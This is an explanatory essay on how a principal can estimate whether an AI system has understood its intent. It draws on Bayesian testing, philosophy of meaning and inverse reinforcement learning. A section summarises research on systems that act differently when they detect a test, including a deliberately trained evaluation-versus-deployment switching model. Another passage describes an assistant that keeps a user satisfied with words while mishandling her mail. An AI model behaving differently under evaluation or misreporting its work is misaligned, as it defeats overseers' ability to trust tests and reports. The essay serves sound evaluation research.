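# Estimating whether an AI system has understood what its principal intends

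## What it means to understand an intent, and how evidence for it is weighed

A person or organisation that gives an AI system a task is the system's *principal*, a term from economics for someone who delegates work to an agent. The *intent* is what the principal wants from the task, including the purpose behind it and the limits the principal takes for granted. The system has to work out the intent from a short request. The principal cannot directly observe whether it has done so, and has to estimate this from how the system restates the request, which questions it asks, what it does in trials and, to some extent, what researchers can read from its internal states. The estimate is most useful before the system acts, because actions such as deleting a file or sending a message can be hard to undo.

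LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, applies the principal-agent framework from economics to AI. In that framework, unequal information can lead an agent to do what the principal does not want, even when both want the same thing. An AI system lacks information about its principal's circumstances, and the principal does not know how the system has interpreted the request.

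### One request and what lies behind it

Suppose a woman tells the assistant in her mail program to clear out her old mail. Taken literally, the instruction leaves open which messages count as old and whether to delete or archive them. She wants only advertisements and finished conversations from more than about two years ago out of the way. Her purpose is to free space, because the account is nearly full and new mail will soon bounce. That purpose settles whether to delete or archive, since moving the messages to an archive folder in the same account would satisfy the instruction but free no space. If she had wanted to reduce clutter instead, archiving would have been better. She also wants to keep her tax records and the letters from her late father, limits she would never think to mention.

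Companies that build such assistants describe the same layers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, gives an example similar to the mail request, in which a user asks for a desktop to be cleaned up and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI classes this as misunderstanding the task and wants its models to respect both the explicit wording and the underlying intent of an instruction. It expects a model working autonomously to fill in details the instructions leave out while keeping side effects under control. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the corresponding document for the Claude models, says that helpfulness does not mean "naive instruction-following".

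People have long wanted machines that understand what they mean. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* recalls a command on Symbolics Lisp Machines called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean". When a user typed it after an error, the machine tried to work out the intended command, and it succeeded surprisingly often. But DWIM only had to repair faulty commands. A request like "clear out my old mail" contains no error and is difficult because it leaves so much unstated.

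The assistant may also have more than one principal. Anthropic lists itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the users of those products. If the woman's employer runs the mail system and has to keep all correspondence for seven years, she and the employer intend opposite things for the same message. Anyone who claims that the assistant has understood then needs to say whose intent they mean.

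### A working definition

Bieger and Thórisson's *Evaluating Understanding* defines understanding in a way that applies well to intents. By its definition, an agent understands a phenomenon to the extent that its internal models capture how the phenomenon's parts relate to each other and how the phenomenon relates to the rest of the world. Perfect understanding would require capturing both kinds of relations accurately and completely, though the paper does not expect completeness in the second kind for anything complex. In the mail example, the first kind connects the purpose with the actions, so large attachments go first because the purpose is to free space. The second kind connects the request with the rest of the woman's life, such as a tax audit that makes a dull receipt from three years ago important.

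To understand an intent is to have a model of it that gives the principal's answer across the situations that matter, including ones that nobody mentioned. Let *a(x)* be the answer that the principal would give in situation *x*, and *m(x)* the answer that follows from the system's model. Understanding requires *m(x)* = *a(x)* in every relevant situation, and above all where a mistake would do the most harm. Simply counting agreements would be misleading, because an assistant with the crude rule "delete everything older than two years" might agree with the woman on 39,950 of 40,000 messages and still have missed her intent if the other fifty were the tax records and the letters.

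A system can meet this definition whether or not it has any experience of meaning something, but it must do more than perform well on familiar cases. Bieger and Thórisson grant that memorisation works in tasks that never change, and that correlations are often enough for prediction, even without any grasp of causes. A good model is most useful in new situations, and nobody can test all of those in advance. Proofs show that even unlimited observation of behaviour can be consistent with several different objectives.

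### Understanding, trying and being able

Suppose the assistant deletes the tax records. It may not have understood that some records must stay. It may have understood this, but training had given it a different aim, such as emptying as much of the mailbox as possible. Or it may have understood and tried to comply, but run a search that matched the wrong messages. The mailbox looks the same afterwards in each case, but the first problem calls for giving the system more information, the second for changing its training, and the third for a better search tool. A good outcome is just as ambiguous, because if the mailbox contains nothing worth keeping, a system that doesn't know to keep some records will still get the right result.

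Writers on AI safety often use "alignment" to describe whether a system is trying to do what its operator wants. In the best-known version of this usage, Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Christiano called this property *intent alignment* in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, but it does not include understanding the intent. He says the definition describes the assistant's motives and leaves out its knowledge and ability. In his example, an assistant buys apples because it believes H likes them, when H really prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it was trying to get what H wants. An aligned assistant would also consider whether to ask H about the fruit first, and could misjudge that too.

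Evidence that a system is trying to help does not show that it has understood what its principal intends. Nor does understanding imply that it is trying to help, since a system can understand a request and still do something else.

Misunderstanding an intent is not always clearly distinct from pursuing something else. A system that works hard to satisfy a badly wrong picture of its principal's wishes behaves much like a system with an unrelated goal. Christiano calls his definition extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear what "motive" means for a machine-learning system. He thinks it is a mistake to equate the motive with the objective that training optimised, since evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness and humans do not in general aim at it.

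OpenAI instead uses the heading "misaligned goals" for misalignment proper, misunderstanding of the task, and deception by a third party, and "execution errors" for mistakes made by systems that understand the task, such as giving a wrong medication dosage. This grouping is reasonable for a list of risks but less useful for estimating understanding, because "misaligned goals" includes both systems that would improve if given more information and systems that would not.

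### When the principal has not decided

So far *a(x)* has looked like a fixed answer key, but it often has blanks. In *How Systems Treat Intent*, Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems and distinguished three kinds of gap between what a user has said and what a system needs to know. An intent is *underconstrained* when any reasonable choice would satisfy it, as when the woman does not care what the assistant names a new folder. It is *underexpressed* when the person has a definite answer but has not conveyed it, as with her father's letters. It is *indeterminate* when the person cares about the answer but will form a preference only after seeing the alternatives, as might be the case with the woman's years of newsletters from a hobby she has half given up.

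How a tester should score the system depends on the kind of gap. For the folder name, *a(x)* is a set of acceptable answers, so a test that accepts only one of them measures luck. The father's letters have a right answer, and missing it is a failure of the model, although the principal's silence explains it. For the newsletters, no answer exists until somebody raises the matter. If the assistant proposes deleting them and she agrees, the proposal may have partly caused her agreement. A tester who then scores the assistant as having read her intent correctly is crediting it with an answer it helped to create.

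Intents also change. Ram and colleagues use the philosopher Michael Bratman's idea that an intention persists until the person carries it out or reconsiders it. If the woman buys more storage on Tuesday, her purpose is gone although her instruction still stands. The system's model of her intent, which was right on Monday, is now wrong even though the system hasn't changed. People's values also shift over longer periods, which Quanta Magazine lists among the obstacles to teaching machines human preferences.

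A system that has understood an intent should therefore recognize what the principal has left undecided as well as what she has decided. For the newsletters, the right value of *m(x)* is "she has not decided". Existing tools do this poorly. Ram and colleagues found that current systems almost never distinguish a tentative preference from a firm commitment. Some disagreement between testers about whether a system understood will also come from what the principal has left undecided, and refining the test will not remove it.

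### How far a test result should move the estimate

A test of understanding has two error rates. The *guess rate* is the probability that a system that has not understood will pass, and the *slip rate* is the probability that a system that has understood will fail. Corbett and Anderson introduced both ideas in Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method that lets tutoring software estimate what a student has learned. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* describes the method's four parameters: the guess rate, the slip rate, the probability that the student knows the skill at the start, and the probability that a student who lacks the skill learns it.

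For a single test of an AI system the first three are enough. Bayes's theorem gives the probability of understanding after a pass:

prior × (1 − slip rate) / [prior × (1 − slip rate) + (1 − prior) × guess rate]

In this example, the principal begins undecided, with a prior of 0.5, and a system that has understood passes either of two tests with probability 0.95. In the first test, the tester asks the assistant whether it should keep tax records. Nearly any system will say yes, whether or not it has understood the request, so the guess rate is 0.8. In the second, the tester plants a message from a shop that closed long ago. The message looks exactly like an advertisement but contains the warranty for a refrigerator that the woman still owns, and the guess rate is 0.2. These rates are invented for illustration, and the results follow from the formula.

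| Guess rate | Weight of a pass | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.75 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

The second column holds the *weight of evidence*, which is the probability of the observation if the system has understood divided by its probability if it has not. For a pass, this is (1 − slip rate) / guess rate. A pass on the easy test barely changes the estimate, but a failure lowers it a lot, because systems that have understood seldom fail that test.

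The arithmetic is simplest in odds. Good's *Weight of Evidence* gives the rule that the final odds of a hypothesis equal its initial odds multiplied by this ratio. Irving John Good, who was Alan Turing's statistical assistant in wartime codebreaking, credits Turing with the name "factor in favour of a hypothesis" for the ratio in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979). Good uses "weight of evidence" for the logarithm of the factor, but here it means the factor itself. Turing's unit for the logarithm, the deciban, corresponds to a factor of about 5/4, which Good considered roughly the smallest weight of evidence that human judgement can perceive. A pass on the easy test gives a factor just below that.

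Passing more easy tests adds evidence slowly. Nine passes on tests with a guess rate of 0.8 together carry about as much weight as one pass on the hard test, but only if the tests are independent both for systems that have understood and for systems that have not. If one shortcut, such as "keep anything that sounds official", gets a system through all nine, the nine passes are little more evidence than one.

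Research on tutoring suggests limits for the guess and slip rates a tester might use. *KT Learning Lab 1*, a set of course notes, reports that Corbett and Anderson kept the guess rate below 0.3 and the slip rate below 0.1, while a later researcher, Joe Beck, required only that the two add up to less than 1. Under the formula, when they add up to exactly 1, a pass has a weight of 1 and carries no information, and when they add up to more than 1, a pass counts against understanding. The notes also give a stricter view from Ryan Baker, who holds that once either rate exceeds 0.5, as already happens in the easy mail test, behaviour no longer means what it appears to mean.

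Slip and guess rates can be hard to determine from data. *More Accurate Student Modeling Through Contextual Estimation of Slip and Guess Probabilities* (Baker, Corbett and Aleven, 2008) describes how different sets of parameters can fit the same student records equally well and still lead a tutoring system to behave differently. Someone testing an AI system has the advantage of being able to create ignorance on purpose, by withholding the information on which the intent depends. Running the test many times without that information and counting the passes gives a rough guess rate, though only for that one way of failing to understand.

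The fourth number from knowledge tracing, the chance of learning, also matters whenever a test reveals something about the intent. An assistant asked about tax records learns from the question that tax records are an issue. A good answer then shows what the assistant understands after being asked, which may differ from the understanding it would have used if nobody had asked.

The prior also needs care. Good points out that an accused person's initial probability of guilt depends on whether one treats them as a random inhabitant of the world or of the village where the crime took place. Similarly, a principal could base the prior on AI systems in general or on this assistant's record with similar mailboxes. The choice matters most when the tests are weak. Someone who starts at 0.9 and watches the assistant pass the easy test ends at 0.91, so nearly all of that confidence came from the prior.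 Good advises judging the ratio directly when the separate probabilities are too small to judge, and splitting the evidence into pieces and checking the judgements against each other.

### Four kinds of test

Bieger and Thórisson propose four kinds of test, which they illustrate with electronic circuits. The mail request will serve as well.

- *Prediction.* The tester supplies some facts and asks for others. Given twenty messages and what the woman did with them, what will she do with the twenty-first? The question can also run backwards: she kept this one, so what might it contain?
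- *Goal achievement.* The tester sets a starting state, a goal and some constraints, for instance to free five gigabytes in a copy of the mailbox without losing anything she would miss.
- *Explanation.* The system has to pick out the causes that matter for a decision, no more and no fewer, and to give further detail on request. A printout of everything it knows would not count.
- *Re-creation.* The system builds the thing anew from other materials. For an intent, this could mean writing instructions from which a new assistant, with a different mail program, would handle the mailbox as the woman would.

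They consider testing prediction alone the least thorough evaluation, and say each additional kind of test improves it. They also recommend changing the situation to find the limits of a model, for example by asking someone who can play tennis how to play it in microgravity. In the mailbox example, one might ask what should happen if the woman died, or if a court ordered her to preserve her correspondence.

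A system may have an accurate model of a circuit and still fail a prediction test because it cannot reason from effects back to causes, or cannot give several answers where several are correct. A tester who sees a failure therefore has to find its source before concluding that the system's model of the circuit is wrong.

They argue for using all four tests because a system without understanding could pass some of them but is unlikely to pass every one. They report no experiment to support this, and the argument's strength depends on the four tests having different shortcuts. When they wrote, almost no AI system could explain its decisions, so a good explanation would have been hard to produce without an underlying model. Language models now produce a plausible explanation for almost any request, so a carelessly built explanation test has a higher guess rate than it did then.

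## What behaviour can and cannot settle in theory

Suppose the woman makes a simpler request than clearing out the mailbox and asks her assistant to archive her old mail. It has archived 300 messages so far, all more than a year old. It may be following the rule "older than a year" or the rule "older than a year and not from family". Both rules fit what it has done, because no old message from her family has come up yet, and another 3,000 messages of the same kind would fit both just as well.

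Both rules give the observed behaviour the same probability, so the 300 messages have a weight of evidence of 1 and leave the prior odds between the rules unchanged. How the assistant handles one three-year-old letter from the woman's sister would be stronger evidence. Suppose, using invented rates, that an assistant with the family exception leaves such a letter alone 95 percent of the time, and an assistant without it does so 5 percent of the time. A letter left alone then has a weight of 19, which raises an undecided principal's probability that the assistant has the exception from 0.5 to 0.95.

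The assistant has the same difficulty when it uses the woman's past behaviour to work out what she wants. Much of the formal work is about machines inferring a person's objective this way, but the same mathematics applies when a person infers a machine's objective from its behaviour.

### Translating an unknown language

Philosophers met this problem in the study of meaning. Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, argued that people learn language entirely from publicly available cues, so we can compare meanings only through people's dispositions to respond to things that others can also observe. He imagined a linguist studying a language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "stage in the life of a rabbit" would also fit, since one is present whenever the other is. The linguist then has to divide the sounds into words and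 guess at English equivalents. Quine held that many sets of guesses would fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, yet give incompatible translations of countless sentences.

Quine's claim is stronger than the point about the mailbox. The sister's letter distinguishes the two archiving rules, but Quine's rival translations fit all possible behaviour, so no further observation could distinguish them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* concludes that there is no fact of the matter about which translation is correct. A principal could accept this and lose little, because two rules that agree about every possible message will archive the same mail.

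Some philosophers think Quine overstated the problem. Dolan (1967) objected that Quine's criteria for judging translations leave out much of the relevant evidence, so the indeterminacy does not follow from them. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* treats the indeterminacy as a matter of degree, and probably not a very high one.

A different reply is that other people are in the same position as the machine. Quine thought the argument applied in principle even to one's own language, since one could translate English into the foreign language with one manual and back into English with its rival. Yet people understand their neighbours well enough to live with them, so this indeterminacy is no special reason to distrust an AI system. But neighbours may understand each other because they interpret what they hear using shared assumptions, and whether those assumptions fit a machine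 is a separate question.

Donald Davidson's essay *Radical Interpretation* (1973) describes one such assumption. An interpreter has to work out what a speaker believes and what the speaker's words mean, and each depends on the other. Suppose the assistant reports that it has archived all the old mail, but a two-year-old message from the woman's brother is still in the inbox. The assistant may wrongly believe the message is recent, or it may not count family letters as "old mail". Under Davidson's *principle of charity*, the interpreter assumes that a speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent, by the interpreter's own standards. Davidson thought interpretation could not start without this assumption. He accepted that several interpretations might remain, and compared the differences between them to the difference between Fahrenheit and Celsius.

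Interpreting an AI system charitably is sensible at the start of a conversation, but it is a poor way to score a test. Where the evidence doesn't show what the system understood, a charitable principal assumes it understood whatever seems reasonable to her. Misunderstandings are most likely to go unnoticed in these cases, so charity raises what the last section called the guess rate.

### Rules and predictions

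Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) gives an arithmetical version of the archiving example. Someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and says 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both functions, so the sceptic asks what fact about her makes 125 the right answer.

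Kripke argued that we cannot answer the sceptic by saying she was disposed to say 125 all along, because dispositions are finite and include mistakes. Someone who often forgets to carry a digit is disposed to give wrong sums, but we still say that she means addition. On Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, no private fact determines what a person means, and she counts as meaning addition when her answers agree well enough with those of her community.

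If the assistant leaves one old receipt in the inbox, a tester sees the same behaviour whether the assistant is following a rule with an exception or has made a mistake. The principal's answers provide a standard for what counts as a mistake, much as Kripke's community does, but only if those answers stay fixed. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that intentions are easy to reconstruct afterwards, and that almost any bad result can then be called unintended. He recommends judging a system against intentions fixed in advance. For a tester, this means writing down the woman's answers before the assistant starts.

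In *True Believers* (1981), Daniel Dennett described a way of predicting behaviour that he called the *intentional stance*. One treats a thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation, and predicts that it will act on them. People predict a chess computer this way when they assume it will make a good move. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and widely is a believer in the full sense. He accepted that if two sets of beliefs and desires predict equally well everywhere, no inner fact makes one of them the right one.

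This is close to the last section's working definition of understanding, which also requires the right answers across situations but no special inner experience. Dennett's condition is demanding, though. Three hundred newsletters and receipts support predictions about other newsletters and receipts, but provide very little evidence about letters from a sister.

### Predicting reactions and knowing what words refer to

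When people say that an advanced AI system will understand what they mean, they may have either of two abilities in mind. The first is predicting how a person will behave depending on the words used, or choosing words to produce that behaviour. The second is connecting the person's words to the things in the world that the person is talking about.

In the mailbox example, an assistant can have the first ability without the second. It can know that the woman will be satisfied if it tells her "I've archived your old mail and kept everything personal" without knowing which messages are personal. As long as she never checks, she will thank it just as she would thank an assistant that does know.

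The claim that a system able to predict her reactions must also share reference with her still needs an argument. A good enough predictor may need the second ability too, because it would have to foresee her reaction when she looks for her sister's letter in March and can't find it. That is plausible if she will eventually discover every mistake, but less plausible for mistakes she never notices. A system that can influence her reactions with words also has another way of keeping them favourable.

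If a test scores the principal's satisfaction with what the assistant tells her, the two abilities give the same result, so the tester has to check the mailbox itself.

### Many objectives behind one course of action

Researchers study these questions formally in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where an algorithm estimates an agent's *reward function* from its behaviour. A reward function formally represents an objective by assigning each outcome a number for how good it is. The usual model has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities of moving between states, and a discount factor γ that determines how much less later rewards count. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in each state.

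Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make an observed policy the best possible one. The policy π is optimal for the reward function R if and only if, for every action a,

(Pπ − Pa)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here Pπ holds the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and Pa holds the same probabilities when the agent takes action a in every state. The term (I − γPπ)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state if the agent keeps to its policy, so the condition means that no single departure from the policy leads to states with a higher expected value. A large set of reward functions usually satisfies these inequalities. R = 0 always does, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, a convention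 that yields a single answer.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish harmless ambiguity from ambiguity that matters. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because the two sets differ only in their units and starting point, much like the temperature scales in Davidson's comparison. Ambiguity matters when two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the observed environment but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

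Amin and Singh showed that an experimenter can remove this ambiguity by choosing the environments. If the experimenter can set any probabilities of moving between a fixed set of states, a small, logarithmic number of environments is enough to recover the reward function up to a change of units. If the choice of environments is restricted, picking the most informative one at each step does nearly as well as possible. The sister's letter is an experiment of this kind. However, no experiment can rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything and just happens to behave this way. The proofs also assume that the agent behaves optimally.

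Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents that choose better actions more often but sometimes take worse ones. Even if an observer knows the exact probability of every action, many reward functions f remain possible. One can pick any value v(s) for each state s, and the reward function

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

will produce the observed policy. Here λ measures how random the choices are, and E[v(s′)] is the average value of the next state. A count of unknowns explains the result. With three states and two actions there are six rewards to find, but the two probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only three independent numbers. Three remain free, one for each state.

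Here the observer cannot separate an action's immediate reward from the value of where it leads. The woman may archive a newsletter because she likes a tidy inbox today, or because she wants to find things more easily next year. Cao and colleagues proved that observing the same agent under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the rewards up to a constant. If she knew the account would close tomorrow and still archived the newsletter, tidiness would be the better explanation.

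Many applications do not need a unique answer. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups together the reward functions that an algorithm could not tell apart even with unlimited data. If all the reward functions in a group lead to the same actions in the intended use, the remaining ambiguity does no harm there. For an assistant that will only ever handle newsletters, the family exception makes no difference. But the range of uses has to be known in advance, and mailboxes receive unexpected messages. Observing behaviour in more varied situations can narrow this kind of ambiguity.

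### Objectives and ways of planning

These positive results assume that the observer already knows how the agent turns its objective into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They described an agent by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which maps R to the agent's policy π, so that p(R) = π. The observer sees only π and has to recover both p and R.

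Let R reward the assistant for archiving old mail and penalise it for archiving recent mail. At least three explanations fit an assistant that archives exactly the old messages:

- A good planner with reward R looks for the actions that score highest, and archives the old mail.
- A perverse planner with reward −R looks for the actions that score lowest. Since archiving old mail scores lowest under −R, it does the same.
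- An indifferent planner archives old mail whatever its reward function is, which may as well be zero everywhere.

All three behave identically in every mailbox, so the sister's letter does not help distinguish them. For any reward function and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to an agent that tries to serve someone after watching her. They show that, whatever policy the agent adopts, some reward function consistent with the observations makes its loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

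When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes an explanation, and found that it does not help. Given a description of a person's policy, it takes very little extra code to specify that they would follow it whatever their goals. Negating both a good planner and its reward function produces the same behaviour and adds only two minus signs. The sensible explanation of a human being is longer because it has to include many details about human error. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planning would have to include the size of such effects and the reasons for them.

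Some parts of this argument are better supported than others. A simple proof shows that the rival explanations exist. Whether they are among the simplest depends on the programming language used to measure complexity, and Armstrong and Mindermann claim this only for languages they consider reasonable. They conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the simplest ones, and support this with qualitative arguments.

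Armstrong and Mindermann also discuss the objection that people judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. They infer that people share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone. They call them *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, would settle the rest. This is close to Davidson's principle of charity, except that someone would have to write the assumptions down for a machine. Assumptions that work between people may not work for AI systems, which lack human bodily experience.

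The theorem shows that a tester can't infer an assistant's model of its principal's intent from its actions alone. The tester can still predict what the assistant will do, since all the rival explanations predict the same actions. To tell whether an assistant deleted the tax records through misunderstanding, a different aim or a bad search, a tester needs some assumption about how the system turns what it has understood into action, and the estimate will be only as good as that assumption.

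### When a system can recognise a test

The discussion so far has assumed that being observed does not change a system's behaviour. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers systems that may act differently when something in the situation suggests a test. It uses the term *normative indistinguishability* for cases where different hypotheses about a system's aims assign the same probabilities to everything an evaluator can observe.

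His theorem has three assumptions. The evaluator sees only a finite set of interactions. The possible systems include some whose behaviour depends on signals correlated with testing. At least two of these systems behave identically in all the observed interactions but differently in others. No test based on those interactions can therefore tell the two systems apart. The proof is short because the third assumption contains most of the conclusion. The theorem leaves open how common such systems are.

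A simulation in the same paper shows how large the difference can be. Two agents cross a grid with deadly lava, and in the test layouts blue guardrails always surround the safe bridge. The first agent avoids lava everywhere. The second takes the safe path when it sees many guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first failed 0.009 percent of the time and the second 0.008 percent. In layouts where guardrails appeared only half the time, the first failed 0.024 percent of the time and the second 48.381 percent.

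Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. On new prompts, it always chose the intended label if the instructions were worded exactly as in training. With reworded instructions, it did so in only 459 of 2,880 cases (15.9 percent), and in two thirds of cases it produced no valid label. Since he trained the switching into the model deliberately, the experiment shows that such a model can exist, but not that ordinary training produces one. The failure under rewording is mildly encouraging for testers, because changing a few words was enough to expose odd behaviour.

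The paper bounds how much a system's behaviour can differ between tests and real use. Let I be the information, in nats, that the system's observations carry about whether it is in a test or in real use, with both equally likely beforehand. The probability of any particular behaviour can then differ between the two by at most √(2I), which is 0.1 when I is 0.005. If a test closely resembles real use, the system's behaviour in the two can therefore differ only slightly, even if it is disposed to behave differently. The bound is useless once I reaches 0.5, and I is difficult to estimate for a real system, but the bound gives testers a reason to plant their test messages in an ordinary mailbox rather than use an obvious quiz.

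Finite testing has limits even when a system never notices it is being tested. Großmann cites a 2026 result by Agarwal that finite observations cannot in general certify a system's behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs. He adds that such results describe the worst case and do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

### How much communication agreement takes

A principal can talk with the system as well as watch it. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculated how much they would have to communicate to reach agreement. In his model, human and artificial agents exchange messages about one or more tasks. Each task has D possible states and an objective that gives every state a score between 0 and 1. Two agents agree when, with probability above 1 − δ, the scores they expect differ by no more than ε.

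The number of messages two agents need depends heavily on whether they start with the same beliefs. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the work, compares the two cases for one task. If the agents start from the same prior probabilities, Scott Aaronson showed that about 1/(δε²) messages are enough, however many states there are. If they don't, Nayebi's procedure needs about D + 1/(ε²δ²), where D is the number of states. Suppose thirty yes-or-no facts about the mailbox matter, so that D is 2³⁰, or about a billion, and ε and δ are both 0.1. Ignoring constant factors, agents with a shared prior need about a thousand messages, while agents without one may need about a billion.

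Those figures are upper limits, and a cleverer procedure might need less. Nayebi also proved a lower limit for any procedure. With M tasks and N agents, some cases require on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits. D enters the lower limit only for a narrower class of procedures, in which the agents first construct a common prior in a particular way and no single message changes their beliefs too sharply. The general result therefore does not show that the woman and her assistant need a billion messages to agree about one request. It matters more for agreement about very many objectives at once, or among many people. Going from two agents to ten multiplies the lower limit by 25.

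When computing power is limited, the procedure Nayebi analyses takes time that grows exponentially with D. He also shows that agents who learn about each other by random sampling can need on the order of 1/ν samples to find a difference of size ν in their starting beliefs. If they differ only about something that comes up once in ten thousand messages, they may need about ten thousand samples to find it. The letters from the woman's father could easily be that rare. Nayebi recommends focusing checks on situations where a mistake would do serious harm, which a tester can do here by asking about the letters.

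Agreement in this sense is weaker than understanding. The woman and the assistant might both expect a plan to score 0.9, but for different reasons. She might believe the letters are safely in a drawer, while the assistant might not know they exist.

### Certainty and useful estimates

Bayes's theorem shows how far ambiguity limits an estimate. Suppose that before testing, the principal assigns a probability of 0.5 to the assistant having understood, 0.48 to misunderstandings that good tests would expose, and 0.02 to misunderstandings that produce exactly the same test results as understanding. As the assistant passes more tests, the probability of a detectable misunderstanding shrinks towards zero. The other two probabilities keep their ratio, so the probability of understanding rises towards a limit of 0.5/0.52, or about 0.96. If the two kinds of misunderstanding had each started at 0.25,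 the limit would be about 0.67.

Ng and Russell's ambiguity rules out certainty in a single environment, but a tester who chooses new environments can make many undetectable misunderstandings detectable and so raise the limit on how confident the estimate can be. Santos-Grueiro's theorem also rules out certainty, and it rules out even a useful estimate when the principal has no good reason to think the system is unlikely to behave differently in tests. Making tests resemble real use weakens this result. Quine's and Kripke's arguments have little effect on the estimate, because rules that agree in every situation call for the same actions. Nayebi's results concern the resources needed to reach agreement, which may be modest for a single request with a few important exceptions.

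Armstrong and Mindermann's result is the strongest. Without some assumption about how the agent plans, the probability of its behaviour under a given objective isn't defined, so Bayes's theorem cannot be applied and the objective cannot be estimated. An assumption as ordinary as "it usually tries to do what it takes the request to mean, and usually succeeds" makes an estimate possible. Observing more of the same behaviour cannot support that assumption, so support has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how the developers trained the system or evidence from its internal states.

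## Studies of how people check that they have been understood

People cannot observe each other's understanding either, so someone who gives instructions to another person has much the same problem as the woman with her assistant. Psychologists, doctors and soldiers have studied how people handle it. In several of these studies, the researcher could ask both sides what they had in mind and compare the speaker's belief that the listener had understood with what the listener had actually understood. The results give error rates for checks that a principal might also try on an AI system.

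### Evidence in ordinary conversation

Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, argued that speaker and listener have to work together to make what is said shared knowledge, a process they called *grounding*. Many other theories of conversation assume that what a speaker says becomes shared knowledge once it is said, at least if nobody objects. In grounding, the speaker presents something, and the listener accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. They are finished when both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes.

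In one recorded conversation, a man asks how much time Norman gets off. His partner says "pardon", so he repeats the question, and the partner replies "oh, only Friday and Monday". The reply answers the question and shows how the partner understood it. If the partner had said "about six hundred pounds a month", the man would have known at once that his question had been misunderstood.

Suppose the woman asks her nephew, instead of the assistant, to clear out her old mail. Clark and Schaefer list five main kinds of evidence that he might give, roughly from weakest to strongest:

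- *Continued attention.* He keeps looking at her and does not seem puzzled.
- *Starting the relevant next step.* He asks for her password.
- *Acknowledgement.* He nods or says "uh huh".
- *Demonstration.* He says, "So the advertisements and the finished conversations can go."
- *Display.* He repeats her words, "Clear out your old mail."

Traum, in *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems*, sees little evidence for this order and objects especially to ranking display above demonstration. A demonstration usually shows more understanding, because a display shows only that the listener heard the words. The nephew could repeat "clear out your old mail" without knowing what his aunt wants. Repetition has a guess rate close to 1 as a test of whether he has understood her intent, so a pass barely changes the estimate.

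Traum also doubts that starting the next step is always evidence, since a person who carries on may not have taken in the remark. He suggests asking whether the reply would have made sense if the remark had never been made, which is close to asking for the weight of evidence. A short answer to a question is strong evidence that the listener understood, because it would make no sense without the question. If the nephew says "I'll come by on Saturday", he could be replying to almost any request, but if he asks whether to start with the largest attachments, he has probably understood that she needs space.

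People do not always seek the strongest available evidence that they have been understood. Clark and Schaefer expect them to want more when the message is complicated or the purpose demanding. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* gives the example of two men who have arranged to meet at a restaurant. If one will be at the bar all evening, he needs less evidence that the other has understood when to come. Clark and Brennan's *Grounding in Communication* (1991) adds that speakers and listeners try to keep their combined effort low. A speaker will often offer a rough description and let the listener ask about it, which can take less work than composing a perfect one.

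The medium also affects how people show that they have understood. Clark and Schaefer report an analysis of questions and answers in their collection of conversations, in which the questioner followed an answer with a remark such as "I see" 36 percent of the time face to face and 50 percent of the time on the telephone. People who cannot see each other nod may need to say more. An AI system that communicates only in text cannot nod or look puzzled, and its principal has no comparable way to see whether it is paying attention.

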